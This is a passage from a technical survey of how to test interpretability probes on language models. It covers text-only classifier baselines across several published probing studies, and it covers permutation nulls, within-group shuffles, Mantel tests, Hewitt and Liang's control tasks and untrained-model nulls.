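Without a conditional probe, we cannot rule out from these scores that the representation adds information beyond spelling, but a check by Gurnee and Tegmark supports the same conclusion. They left one country, state or borough at a time out of the probe's training data and measured the probe's error in locating it, on a scale where 0.5 is random. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries and from 0.26 to 0.43 for boroughs.

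The low floor for songs, films and books may be partly due to how Gurnee and Tegmark split the data. They kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split, so a text classifier could not learn from some of Stephen King's books when he was writing and use that to date the others.

### The Othello board

In Othello, placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model is never given the board state, yet its top prediction for the next move is illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model tracks the board internally, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

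Garg's text-like input is a summary of the moves that leaves out flipping. For each square, it gives whether anyone has played there, which player, and how many moves ago. A classifier with this summary reaches an accuracy of 0.80. Much of that comes from the 46% of squares that are empty, which the summary always identifies. On occupied squares, the classifier is right only 64% of the time. A linear probe on the model's representations reaches 0.74, which is lower than the classifier that uses only the summary. Adding the representation to the summary lowers a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001.

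A linear probe on the same model scores far higher with different labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, Garg's linear probe scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovers 92% of the headroom. Adding the representation to the summary now raises accuracy by 0.18. The turn normally passes after every move, so a black disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next. A probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is to recover the disc's colour, and a weighted sum cannot do that. The score of 0.74 reflects an awkward choice of labels for a linear probe and is weak evidence about whether the model tracks the board.

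It also doesn't count against the original claim, because Li and colleagues called their linear probes poor and relied on nonlinear probes, the best of which erred on 1.7% of squares. Garg's nonlinear probe reached an accuracy of only 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom, but it had fewer training examples, and Garg treats the figure as a lower bound. If the two sets of positions are comparable, an error rate of 1.7% against the same floor would mean that Li's best probe recovered about nine tenths of the headroom.

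Evidence also suggests that the model uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the representation in the direction that turns a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push. Yuan and Søgaard later tested seven language models on the game in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and found that the models learned very similar board features.

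### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found directions in Llama 2's representations that separate true statements from false ones. Their datasets consist mostly of short statements that follow a fixed pattern, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. Garg's text classifier uses single words, pairs of words and runs of characters. It scores close to the 0.50 expected from guessing on most of the datasets, but 0.99 on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements. The number words determine whether such a statement is true, and a pair like "than fifty" shows which number comes second, so a probe can do well on these two kinds of statement without detecting truth.

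It is harder to do well on a dataset with different wording from the one used for training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

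The text classifier scores 0.00, much worse than guessing, because it has learned that a large number in first place means "true", which is always wrong when "larger" becomes "smaller". The 13B model's probe makes almost the same mistake, so it had probably picked up the order of the numbers too. When the training data contain both kinds of statement, a rule that works for one fails for the other, so the probe has to rely on something they share. Probes trained on both kinds transfer almost perfectly to translations, where the text classifier is at chance.

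The claim of a transferable truth direction therefore holds, as long as the training data break the link between wording and truth. The comparison rules out wording as an explanation only where the classifier could learn it from the training statements. True statements also tend to be more probable as text, so a probe may be responding to probability rather than truth, and counts of word fragments cannot distinguish the two.

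### User attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the representations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They could not find real conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write conversations while playing users with given attributes. For a male user, they prompted the model to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender.

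The probes score between 0.94 and 0.98, and Garg's text classifier scores between 0.92 and 0.98. For all four attributes, the probe's score lies within the classifier's 95% interval. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes to steer the model, and these score slightly below the classifier on every attribute. The classifier does as well when it is given only the user's messages. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of what it had learned was specific to how GPT-3.5 plays each role.

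Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. But they read the representation at the end of an added sentence, "I think the gender of this user is". Before the first layer, the vector at that position holds only the last word, "is". Information about the user can reach it only from earlier tokens through attention, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the layers passed along only telltale words.

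This does not refute the original claim, because with a floor of 0.97, a model that represented its user in detail would score nearly the same as one that only detected telltale phrases. Telling them apart requires conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. One way to get these is to rewrite texts to remove the revealing content.

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real users, and after six turns the dashboard was right 78% of the time across age, gender and education. All 19 users had college degrees, 11 were women, and only two were over 35. If none was over 64, a dashboard that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have done better, at 86%.

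Their interventions are better evidence. When they pushed the representation towards one kind of user, GPT-4 judged that the answers changed in the expected direction on 93% to 100% of the 30 questions for each attribute. After they set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. The model evidently uses something correlated with the type of user, although that could still be an association with certain wording or topics.

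### Text baselines from the start

Several studies from 2026 include a text classifier in the original design. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence only if it beats both always predicting the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe for emotions reaches 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for word counts and 10% for guessing.

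The margin between probes and text classifiers can vary within a study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares the two at detecting the operations that make up a chain of reasoning. Probes do better overall in all three models, but text classifiers do slightly better at detecting decomposition (splitting a problem into parts), which tends to come with stock phrases.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measures detection of flattering agreement by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A word-count classifier comes within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes trained on activations for Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. The paper concludes that the activations must hold at least some structure that the text alone does not reveal. These small margins show only that the word-count classifier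 missed something, which a better text classifier might have found.

### Queries with misleading cues

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote queries designed to fool a text classifier. Their labels record whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes anything in the world. They trained linear probes on the representation of the last prompt token. In one misleading query, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The report's name suggests checking a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

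The table gives the percentage of queries for which all three labels were right:

| | Ordinary (920 queries) | Misleading (220 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Word and character runs | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |

Probes on three other models scored 92.5 to 94.8 on ordinary queries and 58.2 to 62.3 on misleading ones. For Llama, the probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points on ordinary queries to 22 on misleading ones, so the probe clearly uses information that these classifiers lack. But the probe's score also fell by 34 points, so the misleading words affect it too. Its lead covered 57% of the gap between the text classifier's score and 100% on ordinary queries, and 36% on misleading ones.

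Knowing which verb carries the request would also be enough to explain the probe's advantage over word counts, without anything more abstract. The labelling rules use the explicit verb to decide whether a request changes the world, so "book a hotel" does and "find a hotel" does not. On misleading queries about this label, the probe scores 97% and word counts score 79%.

Choo and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the misleading queries and kept only those that passed checks by another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which labelled them without seeing the intended answers. This screening may have widened the gap between probes and text classifiers, because it selects for queries that language models label correctly.

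When Choo and colleagues prompted Llama with four examples to classify the ordinary queries in words, it got all three labels right only 68% of the time. They interpret the 26-point gap between this and the probe as information that the model holds but does not reliably express, hence "silent" in the title. But a classifier that used word counts and no language model also beat Llama's answers by 15 points. Both the probe and the word-count classifier were trained on 1,600 labelled queries, which may explain much of the gap.

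### Events later in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested how far ahead a story's events can be predicted from the representations of the model writing it. Four models wrote 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, with more than one label allowed. Three people checked 30 of the stories and accepted 92% of the marked events by majority vote. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. The score is average precision, which is high when events with a label rank above those without it.

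For comparison, Jung and colleagues passed the story so far through a text-embedding model, once as a whole and once in chunks whose vectors they averaged, and trained the same kind of probe on the resulting vectors. The model's own representations had to score significantly higher than both text baselines after Holm's correction for 120 tests. This correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 120, the next by 119 and so on, and no corrected value can be lower than the one before it. With 10,000 resamplings of the test stories, no p-value could be lower than 1/10,001, so the lowest possible corrected value was 0.012.

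All four models reached that value for the next event, against both text scores. Their representations scored between 0.64 and 0.75, ahead of the better text score by 0.04 for Qwen and by 0.08 or 0.09 for the others. No model passed for any later event. Comparing them only with a constant guess would have led to a different conclusion, because all four models beat it for at least four events ahead, and Gemma did so for nine. Three events ahead, Gemma's representations were 0.18 above the constant guess but 0.01 below the better text score. The text so far can help predict later events, since a story about a feud, for example, will probably contain more quarrels.

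The strict correction may hide small advantages. OLMo's lead in predicting two events ahead was 0.027, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.053, so it cannot be distinguished from zero with 100 test stories. The leads also depend on the choice of text input. For three of the four models, an embedding of only the last three sentences predicted the next event better than either of the main text scores. Using it instead would have cut Qwen's lead from 0.041 to 0.034.

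A probe could pass the text comparison even when its direction failed to control the story. When Jung and colleagues pushed OLMo's representations along the direction for changes between characters, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points. Pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma, whose probes scored highest, neither direction worked as intended, and strong pushes made the stories degenerate.

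### What separates the claims that survive

Whether a claim holds up depends on how the label relates to the wording of the test texts, not on the type of model or probe. The same Llama 2 probes pass for countries and fail for New York, and truth probes pass or fail depending on which statements they were trained on. A place name rarely gives the place's coordinates, and a list of moves does not show which discs have flipped, so a probe that predicts these well needs the model's knowledge or computation. In the role-played conversations, however, the instructions to the generator put the label into the text.

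A claim can therefore fail on one dataset and still be true. A researcher can compute the floor before training any probe, and if it leaves almost no room for a probe to score higher, it is better to find other texts.

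## Shuffling the labels: permutation nulls and control tasks

Shuffling the labels measures how high a probe might score by luck, which matters when there are few annotated texts or the researcher has tried many layers. A text classifier measures only how much of the probe's score the words could produce. A restricted kind of shuffle can also control for particular words.

### How a permutation test works

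The researcher first computes the score on the real data, then reassigns the labels to the texts at random and computes the score again. The representations stay as they were, and so does the number of texts with each label. Repeating this B times gives B scores that arise when the labels have nothing to do with the texts. These scores form the *permutation null*. If b of them are at least as high as the real score, then

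p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none does, p is 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles. A p of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 shuffles.

The extra ones in the formula count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler fraction b/B produces too many false positives. If the labels are unrelated to the texts, the real score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. With 20 shuffles, a researcher who accepts b/B of 0.05 or less accepts both b = 0 and b = 1. One of these occurs by chance in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time, which is almost twice the intended rate. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected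 formula is exact when no shuffle repeats another or reproduces the original. Most software allows repeats, and the formula then slightly overstates p, which makes false positives less likely.

The error becomes serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, b/B will be zero for about 30 of them, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero. Tests of individual SAE features carry the same risk. With 1,000 shuffles per feature, about 131 features in a dictionary of 131,072 would have a p-value of zero by chance.

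With the correct formula, a feature in that dictionary would need over 2.6 million shuffles to have any chance of a p-value below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Recording only the highest score of any feature in each shuffle and comparing the real scores with those maxima takes less computation.

After each shuffle, researchers should also repeat every choice that depended on the labels. For example, a researcher who reports the best of 80 layers has to pick the best layer again for each shuffle, because the highest of 80 chance scores is usually well above a typical one.

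### What a free shuffle removes

In the invented threat data, 400 of the 500 sentences with a weapon word are labeled as threats. After a free shuffle, in which any sentence can receive any label, about 250 of them are. The rule "weapon word means threat" therefore goes from being right on 800 of the 1,000 sentences to being right on about 500. Its null distribution has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so its real score of 0.80 is 19 standard deviations above the mean. A probe that only detected weapon words would pass this test with the smallest possible p-value.

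A result driven only by shared words can pass this test because a free shuffle breaks every link to the labels, including the link between the labels and the words. Beating the null therefore shows that the labels are related to something in the representation, which may be just the words. Running more shuffles lowers the smallest possible p-value but does not remove the confound. Shuffling the labels also leaves the model unchanged, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that an effect can be large relative to chance without being large relative to a network with random weights.

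### Shuffling within groups

A restricted shuffle keeps the link between the confounding words and the labels. The researcher sorts the texts into groups that share the confounding words and shuffles labels only within each group. In the threat data, the researcher shuffles labels separately among the 500 sentences with a weapon word and the 500 without. The first group always keeps 400 threat labels and the second keeps 100, but each shuffle assigns them to random sentences within the group.

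*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes the procedure for medical prediction, where a patient's age or sex can be a confounder, like the weapon word. Each round shuffles the training labels and the test labels within groups, trains a new classifier on the shuffled training data, and scores it on the shuffled test data. In simulated data with a strong confounder and a real effect, the restricted null was centered near an AUC of 0.9, and the real score of about 0.98 exceeded it. With a confounder and no real effect, the classifier scored about 0.75, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing but in the middle of the restricted null (p = 0.59). Without confounding, the restricted null was centered at 0.50, as a null from free shuffling would be.

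In the threat data, a retrained probe can still learn the weapon-word rule, because the shuffled labels correlate with weapon words as strongly as the real labels did. Nothing else in the sentences predicts the shuffled labels. If the weapon word is easy to read from the representation, the retrained probes will score near 0.80.

Retraining a probe hundreds of times can be slow, so a researcher may prefer to keep the original probe's predictions and shuffle only the test labels. This gives a lower null than retraining does. The probe agrees with the weapon-word rule on 880 of the 1,000 test sentences (770 that both get right and 110 that both get wrong). After a within-group shuffle, the rule is right 80% of the time on average, whether or not the probe agrees with it. The probe should therefore be right on 704 of the 880 sentences where it follows the rule and on 24 of the 120 where it doesn't,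 for an expected accuracy of 0.728.

A score above 0.728 shows that the predictions contain some information about threats that the weapon word does not, but it doesn't show that the probe predicts threats better than the weapon word does. Another probe that departed from the rule equally often but scored 0.75 would be more than two standard deviations above this null and still five points below the rule. The retrained null is a better guide to how well the weapon word alone predicts threats.

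The spread of the retrained null depends on how the researcher shuffles. Suppose there are also 4,000 training sentences in the same proportions, and the researcher shuffles labels within groups across training and test sentences together. The number of exceptions to the rule in the test set then varies between shuffles, which gives the null a standard deviation of about 0.011. A probe scoring 0.81 would easily beat the free null but fall well within this one's spread. The researcher's actual score of 0.86 is about five standard deviations above this null's mean. Shuffling the test labels separately, as Chaibub Neto does, is more sensitive because it keeps exactly 200 exceptions in the test set. A probe that follows the rule then always scores exactly 0.80, so even 0.81 would be evidence of a little extra information.

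Either way, the extra information is only information beyond the weapon words. The probe might be detecting other words, such as "or else" or "regret", which the groups do not control for. Adding more words to the grouping soon becomes impractical. Ten words, each present or absent, define 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of test sentences. A sentence alone in its group keeps its label in every shuffle, so it contributes nothing to the test.

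When a confounder is continuous, Chaibub Neto divides it into bands and warns that overly wide bands will hide part of the confounding. Bands can also control for many words at once if we score every sentence with a words-only classifier trained on other data, then shuffle the labels within bands of similar scores. Bands of word frequency can be used the same way.

### Where the restricted null sits

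The distance from 0.50 to 0.80 probably overstates the words' share of the score. Chaibub Neto originally proposed reading such a distance as the confounder's share, but a later paper withdrew the proposal. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) shows that this reading usually attributes too much of the score to the confounder.

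Take one feature's activation X, the label Y and the weapon word A, all scaled to have a variance of 1, and call the shuffled label Y*. Averaged over all within-group shuffles,

Cov(X, Y*) = Cov(X, A) · Cov(Y, A)

This is the same product that a partial correlation subtracts. Now suppose that the activation responds to the weapon word with strength θ(XA) and to the threat itself with strength θ(XY), while the weapon word and the threat correlate at θ(AY). The product becomes

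θ(XA) · θ(AY) + θ(XY) · θ(AY)²

The first term is the association that the weapon word contributes. The second arises because sentences with weapon words are more often threats, so a feature that responds to threats will be more active on them. In the threat data the correlation θ(AY) is 0.6. A feature that responded to threats with a strength of 0.5 and not at all to weapon words would still have a null centred on 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. Taking that centre as the words' contribution would wrongly attribute 36% of the feature's association with threats to weapon words.

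The p-value is unaffected, since it assumes that the feature does not respond to threats at all. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also exempt purely associative tasks, such as labelling images. Predicting a label from a text may be one of these, but whether a feature responds to the weapon word or to the threat is a causal question.

### Shuffling items when the data are pairs

Similarity comparisons need a different shuffle because the pairwise distances are not independent. Fifty items give 1,225 pairs, and each item appears in 49 of them. Suppose one of 50 texts is in a foreign language, and the model and the human judges both place it far from the other 49, which they treat as equally close together. The two tables of distances then correlate perfectly, but only because of that one text. If the model and the judges each picked an odd one out at random, they would pick the same text one time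 in 50.

The *Mantel test*, introduced in 1967, accounts for this dependence by shuffling items instead of pairs. The researcher computes the correlation between the two tables, then randomly reorders the items of one table, moving each item's row and column together, and computes the correlation again. After many repetitions, the same formula as before gives the p-value. In the foreign-language example, p is near 0.02, which is correct. Shuffling the 1,225 entries separately would scatter the 49 large distances across the table and almost never restore the match, so p would be as small as the number of shuffles allowed. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys with written descriptions of what activates them, avoids shuffling single entries because the resulting null is implausibly easy to beat.

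Recent comparisons of text embeddings with brain activity use the item shuffle. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) shuffled the stimulus labels 1,000 times before computing the distance tables. Wang, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence*, report two nulls of very different widths. In recordings covering 7,282 distinct words, the null was narrow and the real correlation was significant at 0.001. In another dataset, where they used only the 15 most frequent words, the null was much wider and the real correlation was significant only at 0.05. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, but the shuffle rearranges only 15 items.

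The choice of items to shuffle also limits the conclusion. When a study has at least 12 people, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* by default tests whether the correlation is reliably positive across them, which supports conclusions about people in general. Shuffling the stimuli instead is usually more sensitive, but the result applies only to the people in the study.

A plain Mantel test has the same weakness as any free shuffle, because reordering the human table also breaks its link with word overlap. A partial Mantel test uses the same shuffle but computes the partial correlation, holding a table of word overlap constant. It controls for word overlap only as well as the partial correlation does.

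### Text in its original order

Both versions assume that the items are interchangeable. Sentences from a novel or a conversation are not, because neighbouring sentences share topics and vocabulary and tend to have the same label. A model's representations and the annotations may both change slowly through a text without being otherwise related.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured this problem in simulated maps, where nearby places resemble each other as nearby sentences do. They generated pairs of unrelated variables, each varying smoothly over the map, and tested them at 50 places. Mantel tests set to a 5% false-positive rate detected a connection in 25% to 40% of cases when the variables were smoothest. With 200 places, the rate rose to 55%.

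The partial Mantel test, with geographical distance held constant, did little better. It can remove a steady trend across the map, but real variation is more irregular. In simulations built on real altitude measurements at 196 places in Cameroon, it gave 27.5% false positives. It fails because shuffling one variable destroys its smoothness across the map as well as its link with the other variable. The null distribution then consists of correlations between a smooth variable and a jumbled one, which vary much less than correlations between two smooth variables. The test works if either variable lacks this smoothness to begin with.

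For running text, the remedy is a shuffle that keeps neighbouring labels together. A *circular shift* moves all the labels along by the same random number of sentences and wraps those that pass the end back to the beginning. This preserves the runs of labels and changes only their alignment with the text. A story of 300 sentences allows 299 such shifts, so p cannot go below 1/300. The method also assumes that the text is similar throughout, which is false if, say, the last chapter is a trial scene full of legal terms.

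Another option is to cut the text into blocks longer than a typical run and shuffle the blocks. If every sentence in a document inherits the document's label, the documents are the natural units to shuffle. These methods account for drift, but they still break the link between labels and particular words, so the researcher also needs a words-alone baseline.

### Control tasks

A free shuffle removes the link between words and labels, while a *control task* creates a new, arbitrary one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method. Each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary) receives one random label and keeps it in every context. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew labels from the 45 tags in their corpus, in proportion to how often each tag occurs. "Dog", for example, might be labeled a preposition everywhere it appears.

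They adapted the idea to grammatical structure, where the real task is to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word type always points to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last.

No general rule connects these labels with the language, so a probe can only learn them word by word. The best achievable accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with at least one hidden layer, on the first layer of ELMo:

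| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task but can also memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, a common way to restrain neural networks by switching off random units during training, did not help the MLPs on part of speech.

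For grammatical structure, the more accurate probe was less selective. The simplest probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, while a one-layer MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0. The MLP's selectivity is therefore negative, but it finds structure that the simpler probe misses.

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare ELMo's layers. A linear probe for part of speech is slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6 vs. 97.2) but more selective (31.4 vs. 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there use it as a shortcut. Their explanation fits the results of conditional probing on the same two layers.

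But the higher selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy drops from 71.2 to 65.2. A layer can become more selective just by losing information about word identity, without representing part of speech any better. The pattern also doesn't hold for the simplest probe for grammatical structure, where the first layer is slightly more selective, at 6.7 against 6.2.

Later studies have used the control task as a routine check. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, found that their MLP scored 96% on part of speech and 63% on the control. They judged this selectivity of 33 points to be in line with that of probes other researchers had accepted as valid. This is a reasonable way to check that the probe isn't too powerful, which is all they used it for.

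### What selectivity measures

Selectivity measures how much better a probe does on the real task than at memorising arbitrary facts about words. It is often mistaken for a measure of how much of the annotation lies beyond the words, but a purely lexical annotation can also produce high selectivity. Suppose people label every noun as an animal or not. Apart from a few ambiguous nouns, the word alone determines the label. The vectors for "horse", "goat" and "otter" are similar, so a linear probe can separate animals from other things with a single direction and will score close to 100%. In the control task, "horse" and "otter" may have different labels. The probe has to learn these labels one by one and does much worse, so selectivity is high even though context has contributed nothing.

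Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the words, but not that it did so on the real task. To measure how much the words explain, the researcher still has to train a predictor on them.

### The dispute over memorising

Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task because it gives each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes language hard. For example, "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. The ideal solution is then a lookup table with no learned parameters that returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. They see no reason to prefer probes that do badly on this task, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

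Hewitt and Liang supported selective probes with an example in which the large MLP often tagged the proper noun "Systems" in a company name as plural, probably because it had combined a clue about plural endings with a clue about names. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so choosing the linear probe would increase the total risk of misreading the representation.

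Both objections fit their view that researchers should always use the most accurate probe. They are weaker if the aim is to learn what can easily be read from a representation, because a probe that can memorise the vocabulary may score well on very different representations. Neither side's argument makes selectivity a test for lexical confounds.

A further problem concerns the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested it on GPT-2 with two ordinary probes and a third method. In that method, they trained a sequence of 200 vectors to place before the input, so that GPT-2 itself produced the tag as its next token. They then repeated the control task on a GPT-2 with random weights:

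| Method | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

When GPT-2's weights are random, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common control label, which scores 6.6. Most of prompting's success on the control task therefore depends on what GPT-2 learned in training, even though its selectivity makes it look like the method most prone to learning the task by itself. The ordinary probes also do worse with random weights, but the drop is smaller. Control accuracy reflects both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily it can identify words from the representation, which confounds comparisons between layers or models. Comparing two probes on one representation mostly avoids this problem, provided that both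 get their input in the same way.

### Part-of-speech features in a sparse autoencoder

A study from 2026 shows what can go wrong when selectivity stands in for a lexical baseline. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for parts of speech among the SAE features of Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes on the features of layer 30, using an English corpus with 17 tags, and then gave each word type a random tag as a control. Macro F1 is a score that counts rare and common tags equally:

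| Input and labels | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAE features, real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Input embeddings, real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Layer 30 without the SAE, real tags | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.54 and 0.88 that word identity plays a minor role. They reason that a probe relying only on word identity would fit the random tags as well as the real ones. The results for the input embeddings contradict this conclusion, because these embeddings contain nothing from the context and a probe on them does exactly as well as one on the SAE features. Real tags are easier to learn than random ones because similar words tend to have the same tag, and a probe can use that regularity without any context.

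The SAE features may hold more than lexical information despite the equal scores, and testing this would require a conditional probe. Layer 30's higher score suggests that context contributes some information, part of which the SAE may have lost.

Another result in the study also suggests that the features may respond to particular words rather than to word classes. Bondielli and colleagues counted how many of a tag's most relevant features were needed for 95% of the words with that tag to activate at least one. Prepositions needed 16, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60. They acknowledge that this ordering mainly follows the variety of words in each class. A class with a handful of fixed forms needs only a few features, and each may respond to a single form, so none has to represent the class.

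In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", several features seemed to mark the pronoun. When the researchers put "1." at the start, those features activated on the number instead of "I", so they had been responding to the first token. Assigning each word a random tag cannot expose this kind of confound, because position does not depend on the word.

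## Using untrained models as the null

An untrained model of the same design preserves the link between words and labels, which a free shuffle breaks. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about language, but the texts and labels are the same. A probe trained on its representations often scores far above chance.

### Why random weights still carry the words

In a network with random weights, every token in the vocabulary still has its own fixed vector. The vector is arbitrary, but "knife" gets the same one each time it occurs. Suppose a researcher represents a text of n tokens by the average of its input embeddings, h̄, and applies a linear probe with weights w. The probe computes

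w · h̄ = (1/n) Σ c(v) [w · e(v)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, c(v) is the number of times token v occurs in the text, and e(v) is its embedding. Each word thus has a score, w · e(v), and the probe averages these scores over the text, much as a classifier on word counts does. The probe is less flexible, because 768 weights (in the smaller version of BERT) have to produce scores for about 30,000 tokens. But 768 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some choice of w will give any 768 words whatever scores one likes. That is plenty for an annotation that depends on a few dozen telltale words.

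Untrained networks also preserve similarities between texts. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If two sentences each have ten different words and share five of them, the cosine between their average embeddings will be about 0.5, because only the shared words contribute much. An untrained network can therefore produce a table of distances that follows word overlap.

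The random layers blur the information in a token's embedding but don't erase it, because each layer adds a fixed random transformation of the token and its neighbours to a sum that still includes the embedding. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's control tasks, ordinary probes could identify many words from a GPT-2 with random weights, though fewer than from the trained one.

That difference is a weakness of this null. In the threat example, a probe on a random network could learn that "knife" and "gun" go with threats and score close to 0.80. But if word identity is harder to read from the random network, the probe might reach only 0.74. The trained model's 0.86 would then beat the null by 12 points, and 6 of those points would come from the weapon words being easier to read from the trained model. A researcher who uses an untrained model still needs a words-alone baseline.

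### What to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build an untrained-model null and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each addresses a different question. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise only the autoencoder.

| Version | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
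| All weights random | Word identity, through arbitrary vectors | Training the model contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Learned vectors for single words | The trained layers contributed something |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by that point | Later training contributed something |
| Trained model, untrained SAE | The whole trained representation | Training the SAE contributed something |

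A fully random model is a weak control for lexical confounds. Its vectors for "knife" and "dagger" are unrelated, while a trained model's are similar, so the trained model could outperform it just by representing the meanings of single words.

Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything above them comes closest to a lexical null. The network then has everything that training put into the word vectors but no learned way of combining words. As with conditional probing, a trained layer could still outperform this null just by making information about single words easier to decode.

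Partly trained checkpoints are a less clear null than untrained models because they may already contain some of the effect. Comparing them can still show whether a match appears early in training, when a model may have learned little beyond which words are common and which occur together, or only later.

A null that randomly rotates all the representations can only test claims about individual neurons. The rotation preserves every length and angle, so it leaves similarity scores and the score of an ordinary linear probe unchanged.

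The size of the random weights also matters. Layers with small weights add little to the running sum, so the embedding dominates it, while layers with large weights add enough noise to obscure the embedding. Training can greatly change the size of a model's weights, so a researcher can match the trained model by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each of its weight matrices.

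None of this requires training a new language model. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with random models in place of shuffles, so 20 random models are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

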